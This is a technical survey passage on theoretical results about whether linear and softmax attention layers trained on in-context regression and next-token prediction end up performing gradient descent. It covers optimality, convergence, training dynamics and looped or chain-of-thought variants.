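*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) adds noise to the labels and proves that, for isotropic inputs, every set of weights with the lowest loss produces the prediction of one plain gradient step. This is stronger than the result of Ahn and colleagues, who exhibit one set of weights with the lowest loss. For inputs with unequal variances, the paper draws $w$ from a different distribution, in which large components are more likely in low-variance directions. The best preconditioner is then exactly $\Lambda^{-1}$, up to a step size, so the best preconditioner depends on which tasks the prompts contain as well as on the inputs.

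### How accurate one step can be

For isotropic inputs without noise, a short calculation gives the loss. Let $S=\frac1n\sum x_ix_i^\top$ be the covariance of the inputs in one prompt. A step of size $\eta$ from zero estimates $w$ as $\eta Sw$, and the expected squared error is the expected squared length of $\eta Sw-w$. On average $S$ is the identity, and $S^2$ is $1+\frac{d+1}{n}$ times the identity, so

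$$\mathbb{E}(\hat y_\star-y_\star)^2=d\Big[\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\Big)\eta^2-2\eta+1\Big]$$

The error reaches its minimum of $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ at $\eta=n/(n+d+1)$, which agrees with the theorem. In 20 dimensions, always predicting zero gives an error of 20. The alternatives compare as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Best step size | Error with the best step | Error with step size 1 | Error of least squares |
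|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 10.24 | 21.00 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 6.89 | 10.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 3.47 | 4.20 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0 |

With 40 examples, the best layer's error is still about a third of the error from always predicting zero, although 20 noiseless examples are enough for least squares to find $w$ exactly. The layer does badly because the examples in any one prompt are spread unevenly across directions, even when they come from a distribution that is spread evenly. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the variance is typically about 2.6 along the direction the prompt covers best and about 0.1 along the one it covers worst. A step of size 0.66 therefore gives an estimate about 1.7 times the true weight in the first direction and only 7% of it in the second. Least squares corrects both errors by dividing by the prompt's own variances, but the layer has to use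 a single step size that works tolerably on average.

### How much the architecture decides

The optimality theorems are less surprising given what the layer can compute. Without a softmax, its prediction is a linear function of the query, with coefficients that are fixed linear combinations of three kinds of sum over the context: sums of $x_ix_i^\top$, of $y_ix_i$ and of $y_i^2$.

Symmetry rules out two of these, by an argument close to the proof by Mahankali and colleagues. For every prompt there is an equally likely one with the same inputs and all the labels reversed in sign, and its correct answer is reversed too. The sums of $x_ix_i^\top$ and $y_i^2$ are the same in both prompts, so they would shift both predictions in the same direction, which can only add error. What remains is

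$$\hat y_\star=x_\star^\top A\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i$$

for some matrix $A$. This is a preconditioned gradient step from zero whatever $A$ is. If the inputs are isotropic, rotating them all leaves their distribution unchanged, so the best $A$ treats every direction alike and the step is a plain one.

The architecture and the symmetry of the data therefore determine the form of the solution, and the loss determines only $A$. Mahankali and colleagues point out that the ideal predictor for their noisy data is ridge regression, which the layer cannot represent because it requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs. The theorems therefore don't show that training would still lead to gradient descent if the layer could represent a better method.

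Their theorem on nonlinear targets shows the same limitation. The labels can come from random nonlinear functions, such as deep neural networks with random weights. If neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the function's sign changes the distribution of functions, the lowest-loss layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, though perhaps with a different step size. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complex structure in the labels.

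An extreme case is $y=s\,|w\cdot x|$, where $s$ is a random sign fixed within each prompt. These functions satisfy both conditions but have no linear trend, so the best step size is zero and the best layer predicts zero for every query. This is still formally one step of gradient descent on linear regression, but the examples in the prompt have no effect on the prediction.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same layer without mentioning gradient steps. It multiplies each component of the average of $y_ix_i$ by each component of the query, which gives $d^2$ products, or 400 in 20 dimensions. The layer's prediction is a fixed linear function of these products. Training the layer amounts to a linear regression across prompts, with one coefficient per product, and the best coefficients are the entries of $\Gamma^{-1}$.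 When prompts are long, the solution approximates linear regression within each prompt. The gradient-step description is therefore one of several exact descriptions of a single layer.

### Whether training finds these weights

Training could still fail to reach the optimum, because the loss is not convex and has a flat point at zero, like the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$ in the earlier two-weight example. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) prove the convergence claim for this layer under specific conditions. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They average the loss over infinitely many prompts, so there is no sampling noise and the layer has no fixed set of prompts to memorize. They also merge the key and query matrices into one matrix, and the value and projection matrices into another.

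Training starts with only one nonzero entry in the merged value matrix. This entry copies labels into the label slot and equals a small number $\sigma$. In the merged key-query matrix, only the block that compares inputs with inputs is nonzero, and it equals $\sigma$ times a random matrix with norm 1 and no negative eigenvalues. The scale must satisfy $\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|\sqrt d<2$, where $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. For 40 examples with isotropic 20-dimensional inputs, $\sigma$ must be below about 0.54.

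From any such start, gradient flow converges to weights with the lowest loss. In the limit, the key-query block is proportional to $\Gamma^{-1}$, and the value entry has the matching scale. The layer therefore makes the prediction that Ahn and colleagues found to be optimal. For isotropic inputs, these weights differ only in scale from the ones that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand.

The proof first shows that the blocks which start at zero stay at zero, which leaves one matrix and one number to follow. It then establishes a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

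$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\mu\,(L-L_{\min}),\qquad\mu>0$$

The gradient therefore cannot be zero anywhere along the path unless the loss is already at its minimum. Since gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$.

The two-weight example shows how this is possible when the loss has a flat point. The squared gradient in that example is $(a^2+b^2)(ab-1)^2$, which is $2(a^2+b^2)$ times the loss. If $a$ and $b$ both start at a small positive number $s$, they grow until $ab=1$, so $a^2+b^2$ never falls below $2s^2$ and the inequality holds with $\mu=4s^2$. If $s=0$, the inequality fails and the weights never move. In the theorem on attention, $\mu$ also goes to zero as $\sigma$ does.

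The theorem advances on the optimality results, which locate the minimum but do not guarantee that gradient flow reaches it. However, the starting point sets to zero the same blocks that are zero at the optimum, so the layer's prediction has the form $x_\star^\top A\sum y_ix_i$ before training begins. The untrained layer already performs a preconditioned gradient step with a small random preconditioner, and training replaces that preconditioner with the right one. The theorem therefore does not show that a layer starting with some other procedure would move to gradient descent. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave open whether the result holds for other random starting points or for stochastic gradient descent with finite step sizes.

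A layer trained to the lowest loss can still be a poor regression method. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett divide the attention output by the number of examples in the prompt, so a longer prompt does not automatically produce a larger step. But the step size is still tuned to the length of the training prompts. In the isotropic case, a layer trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions keeps its step size of 0.66 when given unlimited examples, so it recovers only 66% of every weight and has an error of about 2.4.

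Inputs on a different scale from those in training cause larger errors, as in the earlier worked example. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that doubling every input in a long prompt makes the predictions about four times too large. Training on varied inputs does not solve the problem. They also consider prompts whose inputs have a different random variance in each direction, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again converges to the lowest loss, but with very long prompts the average prediction is only a third of the correct value, because the layer applies the same preconditioner to every prompt.

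In their experiments, larger nonlinear transformers with the GPT-2 architecture (an early OpenAI language model) handled such changes better. When the variances at test time were largest, these models were still less accurate than least squares, even if they had trained on varied inputs. Their success on milder changes suggests they were not limited to a single gradient descent step with a fixed preconditioner.

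The assumption of infinitely many prompts also matters. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve the training dynamics exactly for a finite number of prompts. They fix the value matrix at the identity, so the prediction is linear in the remaining weights and the loss is convex. In 20 dimensions, 420 weights affect the prediction. With fewer than 420 prompts and no penalty on large weights, the loss is flat along some directions in weight space. Gradient flow never moves the weights along those directions, so the trained layer keeps part of its random starting point and may not end at the best gradient step.

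### The effect of separate key and query matrices

Transformers in practice keep the key and query matrices separate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues compare separate and merged matrices and find that training leads both versions to the same prediction rule by different paths.

With merged matrices and a small random start, the loss stays nearly constant for a while and then drops once. For isotropic inputs, they derive the layer's step size at training time $t$:

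$$\eta(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt d\,t/\tau}}{\big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\big)\big(e^{2\sqrt d\,t/\tau}-1\big)+\sqrt d/w_0^2}$$

Here $w_0$ is the initial size of the weights and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The curve is S-shaped and levels off at $n/(n+d+1)$. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and $w_0=0.01$, the step size is below a tenth of its final value until about $0.9\tau$ and above nine tenths of it by about $1.4\tau$. In this case the layer performs a gradient step throughout training and only the size of the step changes, even though the sudden drop in loss can look like the discovery of an algorithm.

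When the key and query matrices are separate, the layer learns one direction at a time. In the simplest version, these matrices have rank one, so each head compares inputs along a single direction. The training dynamics then have $2^d$ fixed points, one for each subset of the directions of variance (the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$) that the layer could have learned. Training from a small initialization passes close to only $d+1$ of them, as the layer learns the directions in order of decreasing variance. The loss plateaus before each drop.

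One simulation uses four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and prompts of 31 examples. The formula for the loss gives plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final value of 0.14, which the simulated runs match closely. With small initial weights, the time needed to learn a direction grows as the inverse square of its variance, so the last direction takes about 16 times as long as the first. If the heads have a higher rank, each can learn several directions, and some plateaus shrink or disappear.

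Zhang, Singh and colleagues interpret the layer at each plateau as performing principal component regression, which is linear regression restricted to the few directions in which the inputs vary most. This interpretation is a good approximation for long prompts. But the layer's prediction also has the form $x_\star^\top A\sum y_ix_i$, where $A$ is zero in the directions the layer hasn't yet learned, so the prediction is also a preconditioned gradient step. The layer stores the directions in its weights, whereas standard principal component regression would compute them from the examples in the prompt.

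In experiments with softmax layers, the loss also dropped once when the matrices were merged and several times when they were separate. Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in linear layers, and at the largest scale tested, the loss fell smoothly.

### The effect of the training optimizer

Engineers usually train large transformers with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that Adam outperforms stochastic gradient descent on linear attention, as it does on full transformers, so the simplified setting reproduces at least some of the practical differences between optimizers. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, making it equally strong in all the directions it affects. This prevents a few dominant directions from growing first.

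In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse a simplified form of Muon on the linear regression task with separate key and query matrices. They prove that all the heads learn at once and that training avoids the plateaus. The time to learn a direction scales as the inverse cube root of its variance. For the four directions in the earlier simulation, the slowest would take about 1.6 times as long as the fastest, instead of 16 times. The theorem assumes as many heads as dimensions and starting weights already aligned with the directions of variance, and it leaves out momentum, the running average of past gradients that the full optimizer uses.

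In this one-layer problem, the choice of optimizer affects how the layer learns but not the prediction rule it ends up with, because only one rule has the lowest loss. If training stopped early, gradient flow would leave a layer that had learned some directions fully and the rest not at all, while simplified Muon would leave one that had partly learned many of them.

The optimizer can also affect which solution training reaches when several fit the training data equally well. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, the network continued sequences with steps of −2 nearly as well as those with steps of 2, although the training data contained no steps of −2. After training with Muon, it did poorly on sequences with steps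 of −2. A proof that gradient flow leads to a particular algorithm therefore may not apply to a larger network trained with another optimizer, even if the architecture and the data are the same.

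## Does next-token prediction lead to the same solution?

The convergence theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett covers few-shot regression training, whereas language models learn by predicting each next element of a sequence. In the usual simplified version of that task, a hidden matrix $W$ maps each vector to the next, $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, and every sequence has a new $W$. If a network fits an inner model $\Phi$ to the sequence, as the mesa-optimization hypothesis proposes, it should arrive at $\Phi=W$.

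### How autoregressive training changes the problem

In few-shot regression, the inputs are independent of each other and of the task, and only the query's label contributes to the loss. In autoregressive training, every position contributes to the loss, and each element is a target at one step and an input at the next. The hidden rule therefore generates the inputs as well as the labels, so the inputs' statistics depend on the rule.

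Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why this is a problem for a single layer in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*. The fixed preconditioner of the regression theorems suits inputs with the same covariance in every task, but in a sequence the covariance changes with $W$. Their simplest case is a noisy one-dimensional sequence, $x_t=wx_{t-1}+\xi_t$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. If the noise $\xi_t$ has variance 1, the elements of a long sequence have variance $1/(1-w^2)$, which is 1.33 for $w=0.5$ and 5.26 for $w=0.9$. A gradient step sized for $w=0.5$ would give an estimate of about 3.6 when the true $w$ is 0.9.

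Cole and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of one linear attention layer (with a few parameters fixed to simplify the analysis) stays above a positive constant no matter how long the sequence is. If the examples are independent, the error of one layer goes to zero as the prompt grows. They also construct a deeper network whose error goes to zero as the sequence grows. It uses the same iteration as von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 2, and its depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. They leave open whether training finds such a network.

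*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy sequences in which each value depends linearly on several previous ones. The best linear attention layer predicts worse than the best linear predictor at every finite context length, but the gap closes as the context grows. This doesn't contradict the result of Cole and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues choose the layer's weights separately for each process, while Cole and colleagues require one set of weights to work for every $w$. In-context learning needs a single set of weights, since every sequence follows a new rule.

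### The weights with the lowest loss

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, worked out which weights are best for noiseless sequences. Their matrices $W$ are diagonal, and the diagonal entries $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are random complex numbers of length 1. A complex coordinate represents two real ones, and multiplying it by $\lambda_j$ rotates it by a fixed angle without changing its length. Each coordinate therefore rotates at its own speed. Every sequence starts with the vector of all ones.

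Each token contains the current and the previous element, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Sander and colleagues also require every block of the layer's matrices to be a multiple of the identity, which leaves six adjustable numbers. Under these assumptions, the lowest loss belongs to one gradient step from zero on the least-squares loss of the sequence so far. For sequences of length up to $T_{\max}$, the best step size is

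$$\eta=\frac{\sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}}T}{\sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}}\big(T^2+(d-1)T\big)}\approx\frac{3}{2T_{\max}}$$

This step size is a compromise between positions, because the inner loss is a sum and its gradient grows with the length of the context. In long sequences, the prediction is about half the correct value a third of the way through, correct at two thirds, and one and a half times the correct value at the end.

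The result also depends on the paired tokens. Sander and colleagues repeated the analysis with one element per token, several attention heads, diagonal matrices and learned positional weights. The weights with the lowest loss then have no error at all, and they do not perform gradient descent. They compute

$$\hat x_{T+1}=(\bar x_{T-1}\odot x_T)\odot x_T$$

where the bar is the complex conjugate and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The bracket compares the last two elements and recovers each coordinate's rotation, which the layer applies once more to the last element. If a coordinate has gone through $1$, $i$ and $-1$, the bracket is $\bar i\cdot(-1)=i$, and the prediction is $-i$, which is correct. The earlier elements play no part.

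This solution needs at least one head per coordinate. It also requires the network to predict from the second-to-last position while attending to the last element, which Sander and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the coordinates come in conjugate pairs, so that $W$ is an ordinary real rotation, half as many heads are enough. The layer then uses a trigonometric identity to compute the rotation by twice an angle from the rotation by that angle. So even for these simple sequences, whether gradient descent is the best procedure depends on how the sequences are formatted as input.

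### When training converges to a gradient step

Sander and colleagues' result on paired tokens concerns the minimum of the loss when the weights are restricted to the diagonal form. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction and followed the weights through training. They kept the paired tokens and the diagonal $W$ with entries of length 1, but drew the first element $x_1$ from a distribution. They trained one linear attention layer by gradient flow on the squared error, summed over all positions from the second onwards. The layer divides its attention output by $t-1$, the number of pairs in the context, which removes the dependence on context length described above.

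Training starts with only two nonzero blocks, $a_0I$ in the merged key-query matrix and $b_0I$ in the merged value matrix, which are the blocks the hand-built gradient step uses. As in the regression theorem, the untrained layer therefore already performs a gradient step, and only the step size is wrong.

The theorem requires a condition on the moments of $x_1$. Take any product of powers of up to four different coordinates. If one of those coordinates appears only to the first power, the product must average to zero. For example, the averages of $x_{11}x_{12}$ and $x_{11}x_{12}^2$ must both be zero, where $x_{1j}$ is coordinate $j$ of $x_1$. The following moments must also be finite and the same for every coordinate $j$:

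$$\kappa_1=\mathbb E[x_{1j}^4],\qquad \kappa_2=\mathbb E[x_{1j}^6],\qquad \kappa_3=\sum_{r\ne j}\mathbb E[x_{1j}^2x_{1r}^4]$$

A Gaussian vector with independent coordinates of equal variance and mean zero meets the condition.

The condition keeps the gradients of all the other weights at zero. The two blocks then remain multiples of the identity, $aI$ and $bI$, and the whole training process reduces to two equations:

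$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=b\,(c_2-c_1ab),\qquad\frac{db}{d\tau}=a\,(c_2-c_1ab)$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, $c_2=(T-2)\kappa_1$ and $c_1=(T-2)\kappa_2+\kappa_3\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac1{t-1}$, for training sequences of length $T$. This is gradient flow on $\frac{c_1}{2}(ab-c_2/c_1)^2$, which is the earlier two-weight loss with a different target and scale. A Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality again rules out other stopping points along the way. Unless training starts with $a_0=-b_0$, in which case both numbers shrink to zero or stay there, the product converges to

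$$ab=\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2+\frac{\kappa_3}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac1{t-1}}$$

The trained layer's prediction is

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\Big(\frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^*\Big)x_t$$

where the star is the conjugate transpose. The bracket is the inner model $\Phi$ after one gradient step from zero on the least-squares loss $L_t(\Phi)$, with step size $ab/(t-1)$. Zheng and colleagues therefore prove the convergence claim for autoregressive training, under these conditions. Their theorem does not show that the resulting predictions are accurate.

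### Why the predictions can still be poor

Substituting $x_{i+1}=Wx_i$ into the prediction gives

$$\hat x_{t+1}=W\,(ab\,S_t)\,x_t,\qquad S_t=\frac1{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^*$$

The correct answer is $Wx_t$, so the layer succeeds only if multiplying by $ab\,S_t$ leaves $x_t$ unchanged. The matrix $W$ only rotates each coordinate, so each one keeps the magnitude it had in the first element. Because the coordinates rotate at different speeds, the off-diagonal entries of $S_t$ average toward zero as the sequence grows. $S_t$ therefore approaches a diagonal matrix with entries $x_{1j}^2$, which differ from one sequence to the next, and the prediction for coordinate $j$ approaches $ab\,x_{1j}^2$ times the correct value.

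Suppose the coordinates of the first element are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is $3\sigma^4$ and the sixth is $15\sigma^6$. For long training sequences the term with $\kappa_3$ vanishes, so

$$ab\to\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6}=\frac1{5\sigma^2},\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\frac{\hat x_{t+1,j}}{x_{t+1,j}}\Big]=ab\,\mathbb E[x_{1j}^2]\to\frac15$$

On average, the layer predicts a fifth of the correct value. A longer context at test time doesn't change this.

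The average hides large differences between sequences. In one dimension with $\sigma=1$, a sequence that alternates between 1 and −1 should continue with 1 after −1, but the layer predicts 0.2. For a sequence that alternates between 2 and −2, the layer predicts 1.6 instead of 2, and for 3 and −3 it predicts 5.4 instead of 3. The prediction is right only when the magnitude is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24.

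The step size is not a failure of training, because no other value would give a lower loss. In a long context, the expected squared error per coordinate is

$$\mathbb E\big[(ab\,x^3-x)^2\big]=15\sigma^6(ab)^2-6\sigma^4(ab)+\sigma^2$$

which is smallest at $ab=1/(5\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, the error is then 0.4, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A step size of 1 would make the average ratio exactly right but raise the error to 10, because large coordinates would overshoot badly. By squared error the layer is therefore better than the figure of one fifth suggests, but 40% of the error remains no matter how much context it has.

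Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found a similar shortfall in regression when they varied the input variances between prompts. In autoregressive training, it arises even when the first element is drawn from an ordinary Gaussian, because that element sets the scale of the rest of the sequence.

Because $W$ is diagonal and there is no noise, dividing any element in the context by the previous one, coordinate by coordinate, recovers $W$ exactly. Least squares would also recover it in the one-dimensional example, but one linear attention layer cannot do the division that both methods require. So a network can converge to an in-context optimizer with the best step size available to it and still predict badly.

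Zheng and colleagues show exactly when the trained layer does succeed. Given the earlier moment condition, its predictions approach the correct ones for long training and test sequences if and only if $\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2}S_tx_t$ approaches $x_t$. They note that common distributions such as the Gaussian, gamma and Poisson fail this test. Their example of a distribution that passes is sparse. The first element has a single nonzero coordinate, chosen at random, with value $c$ or $-c$. Then

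$$\kappa_1=\frac{c^4}{d},\qquad\kappa_2=\frac{c^6}{d},\qquad\kappa_3=0,\qquad ab=\frac1{c^2}$$

The only nonzero entry of $S_t$ is $c^2$, which the step size cancels, so the prediction is exact from the second position onwards.

The layer succeeds here because the nonzero coordinate always has the same magnitude, not because the vector is sparse. If every coordinate were independently $c$ or $-c$, $S_t$ would approach $c^2I$ for almost every $W$, and the predictions would again become correct in long sequences. But as in regression, the fixed step size works for only one input scale.

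### A first element of all ones

Sander and colleagues studied sequences that start with a vector of ones. These sequences violate the moment condition because the product of two coordinates averages 1 instead of 0. Zheng and colleagues analysed this case in two ways.

They first forced the two blocks to stay diagonal by setting the gradients of their off-diagonal entries to zero. Training then converges to one gradient step with

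$$ab=\frac{1}{1+\frac{d-1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac1{t-1}}$$

In five dimensions with sequences of length 100, this is about 0.83, and it approaches 1 as the training sequences get longer. Since all coordinates have magnitude 1, $S_t$ approaches the identity, so this layer would predict well.

Without the masking, training does not end at the plain gradient step. Suppose the weights have that form, with blocks $aI$ and $bI$. Each off-diagonal entry of the value block then has the gradient $a^2b\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t-1}$, which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. Training therefore cannot stop at any plain gradient step that makes a nonzero prediction, wherever it starts. The proof does not identify where training does stop.

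Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the general solution is a form of preconditioned gradient descent, by analogy with regression on inputs of unequal variance. In their simulations with an all-ones first element, the two blocks converged to dense matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ with strong diagonals, and the other relevant blocks converged to zero. The prediction is then

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\frac1{t-1}\,M_2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^*\Big)M_1x_t$$

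The sum in the middle is the direction of the first gradient step, and the matrices on either side rescale and mix its components. Any layer in which only these two blocks are nonzero has this form, so we learn little about what $M_1$ and $M_2$ do by calling it "preconditioned gradient descent". The simulation's informative result is that the other blocks vanish. The strong diagonals also fit the theory, because near the plain gradient step the off-diagonal gradients grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length, while the terms that determine the diagonal grow in proportion to the length itself.

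### Simulations with less restricted starting points

Zheng and colleagues checked their theorems on 10,000 training sequences of length 100 in five dimensions, using ordinary gradient descent for 200 epochs. They started $(a,b)$ at (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 2). For Gaussian first elements with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, the product $ab$ converged to about $1/(5\sigma^2)$ from every start, and the predictions averaged a fifth of the correct values. For the sparse distribution, $ab$ converged to $1/c^2$ and the predictions converged to the correct values. They also trained on sequences of only five elements. For these, the formula for $\sigma=1$ gives a product of 0.13 rather than 0.2, and training again reached the predicted value.

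The more informative runs started from random Gaussian weights, which the theorem does not cover. With both the Gaussian and the sparse first elements, the trained matrices had the same diagonal structure, but their diagonal entries were no longer equal. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each coordinate. The test results matched those from the diagonal start. In a long context, the prediction depends only on the product of the two diagonal entries for each coordinate, so the individual entries can differ without changing it.

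These runs partly address the objection that, in the theorem, the layer already performs a gradient step when training begins. In this small problem, at least, a layer that starts with random weights also ends up performing one.

### How far this setting is from text

The theorem assumes that each token already contains the previous element, so the network never has to learn the pairing. This assumption matters because, in Sander and colleagues' second analysis, the best layer without paired tokens used a different procedure. Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, prove that one causal softmax layer with two heads, followed by a feedforward layer, can build the pairs to any precision from ordinary tokens with positional codes. They then construct deeper networks, including softmax ones, that predict certain linear and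 periodic sequences with an error that vanishes as depth and sequence length grow. Their matrices don't have to be diagonal. But these existence results don't show that training would find the pairing layer and the optimizing layers together.

Softmax attention is another gap in the theory. Sander and colleagues could not find a natural expression for the best weights of a softmax layer, even in one dimension. In their experiments with diagonal $W$, softmax networks failed to learn the hidden rule.

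The theorem also covers only one layer, and extending it to more appears difficult. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites just two earlier analyses of training in networks with several softmax attention layers. Both use discrete data with a fixed causal graph, and both train the layers one at a time.

Text consists of discrete tokens, and no known linear rule turns each one into the next. Sander and colleagues offer weak support for the linear model with an experiment on *Moby-Dick*. They converted the novel into about 325,000 GPT-2 token vectors with 1,280 dimensions, cut them into sequences of five, and fitted a matrix to each sequence. When they shuffled the tokens first, four times as many sequences had a noticeable fitting error. But four transitions between linearly independent vectors can always be fitted exactly in 1,280 dimensions, so errors arise mainly when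 a token repeats within a sequence and is followed by different tokens. The experiment detects that kind of repetition and doesn't test whether a linear rule predicts text.

Some later work analyses training on discrete tokens, but on different problems. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) concerns recall, where the network retrieves an item from its context rather than fitting a model to it. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) is closer to language modelling, since it covers next-token prediction with the usual cross-entropy loss, random Gaussian initialization, and learned token vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary. It proves that a noisy form of gradient descent with weight decay reaches accurate predictions. But its model predicts from only one token at a time, and the transition probabilities stay fixed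 throughout training, so the model stores them in its weights and has nothing to learn in context.

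## What is proved for deeper networks, softmax attention and step-by-step outputs?

A single linear attention layer takes at most one gradient step per forward pass, so theorems about it cannot show whether training produces a procedure that repeats steps. Later papers study networks that repeat the layer, write out intermediate results, or use softmax attention. In all of them, the training targets matter as much as the architecture. Targets taken from the intermediate results of gradient descent teach the network that procedure directly, while a network trained only on correct answers has to find a procedure without being shown the steps.

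### Repeating one layer

A looped transformer applies the same layer several times with the same weights. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear attention layer looped $K$ times and trained on few-shot regression. The loss measures only the error in the prediction for the query, so the targets contain no intermediate steps.

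They do restrict the weights. The layer compares inputs through an adjustable matrix $A$, and its values are the labels plus a linear function of the inputs with adjustable coefficients $u$. If $u$ is zero, every pass is a preconditioned gradient step whatever $A$ is, and $K$ passes starting from zero leave the error

$$w-w_K=(I-AS)^K\,w$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the lowest loss has $u=0$ and $A$ close to the inverse of the covariance of the training distribution. The best network in this family therefore performs $K$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. "Enough" is a demanding condition, since two loops in ten dimensions require about 655 million examples per prompt. In their experiments with isotropic inputs, $A$ came out very close to the identity even when the prompt had fewer examples than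 dimensions.

A separate theorem follows training by gradient flow, with $u$ fixed at zero and isotropic inputs. It rests on an inequality that holds until the loss reaches a floor set by the length of the prompt:

$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\tfrac1{16}\,L^{\,2-1/K}$$

For $K=1$ this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality used in the one-layer proofs. More loops make the loss flatter near its minimum, so training slows as the loss falls. For example, in one dimension with a very long prompt, two loops give the loss $(1-a)^4$, whose squared gradient is 16 times the loss to the power 1.5. For two loops, the bound on training time grows tenfold each time the loss falls by a factor of 100. As in the one-layer theorem, the untrained network already performs gradient descent, and training only corrects the preconditioner.

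These bounds do not show that looping helps. Huang and colleagues point out that a single gradient step has a smaller error than the looped network is guaranteed to reach. With a billion examples in ten dimensions, the bound for two loops is about 0.8, while the best single step has an error of about 0.0000001. The weakness is in the bound, because two steps really are better than one. With 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, the best single step has an error of about 0.11, and two steps of size 1 bring it below 0.003. Huang and colleagues estimate the relevant averages more tightly and prove that gradient flow brings the loss down to the order of

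$$\Big(\frac{K^2\,d\log^2 d}{n}\Big)^K$$

for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with $K$ proportional to $\log d$. The exponent $K$ is the improvement, since it makes the attainable error shrink as loops are added.

Networks trained with two or five loops also kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. This is because each loop multiplies the error by $I-AS$, which shrinks the error as long as the variances in the prompt stay below about twice those seen in training.

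Ordinary transformers have separate weights in every layer. Gatmiry and colleagues credit Ahn and colleagues with showing that, for these models, some points where the training loss has zero gradient correspond to gradient descent, but nobody had shown that training reaches those points. In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, $K$ separate layers reached about the same loss as one layer looped $K$ times, which is encouraging, although equal losses don't imply equal weights.

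### Writing out each step

Language models can also repeat a computation by generating text. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of its input. Huang and colleagues study this with a task in which one linear attention layer has to output the hidden weight vector $w$ instead of a label.

Each example occupies one token, and a further token holds the current estimate $\hat w_t$ and the constant 1. In the hand-built solution, the attention score between the estimate and example $i$ is $\hat w_t\cdot x_i-y_i$, which is the prediction error on that example. The value is $-\eta x_i$. Averaging the products and adding them to the estimate gives

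$$\hat w_{t+1}=\hat w_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat w_t\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

The network appends this vector to its input and runs again. Unlike the one-layer construction for predicting labels, this one stores the fitted weights.

If the network must answer without generating intermediate steps, it again achieves the lowest loss by implementing one gradient step of size $n/(n+d+1)$, and the error can be large. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 1,000, and the best single step has about 91. The variance of the inputs in such a prompt ranges from about 0.47 to 1.73 across directions. Each step of size 0.5 therefore removes at least 23% of the remaining error in every direction, and 26 steps bring the total squared error below 0.001. Because each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor, the number of steps needed grows only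 with $\log d$.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training finds this solution. They compute the iterates of gradient descent for every training prompt and use them as targets, except at the last step, where the target is the true $w$. During training, the network's input contains the correct earlier iterates instead of its own outputs (teacher forcing). Only the blocks of weights that the construction uses start at nonzero values, with suitable signs, and one number stays fixed throughout.

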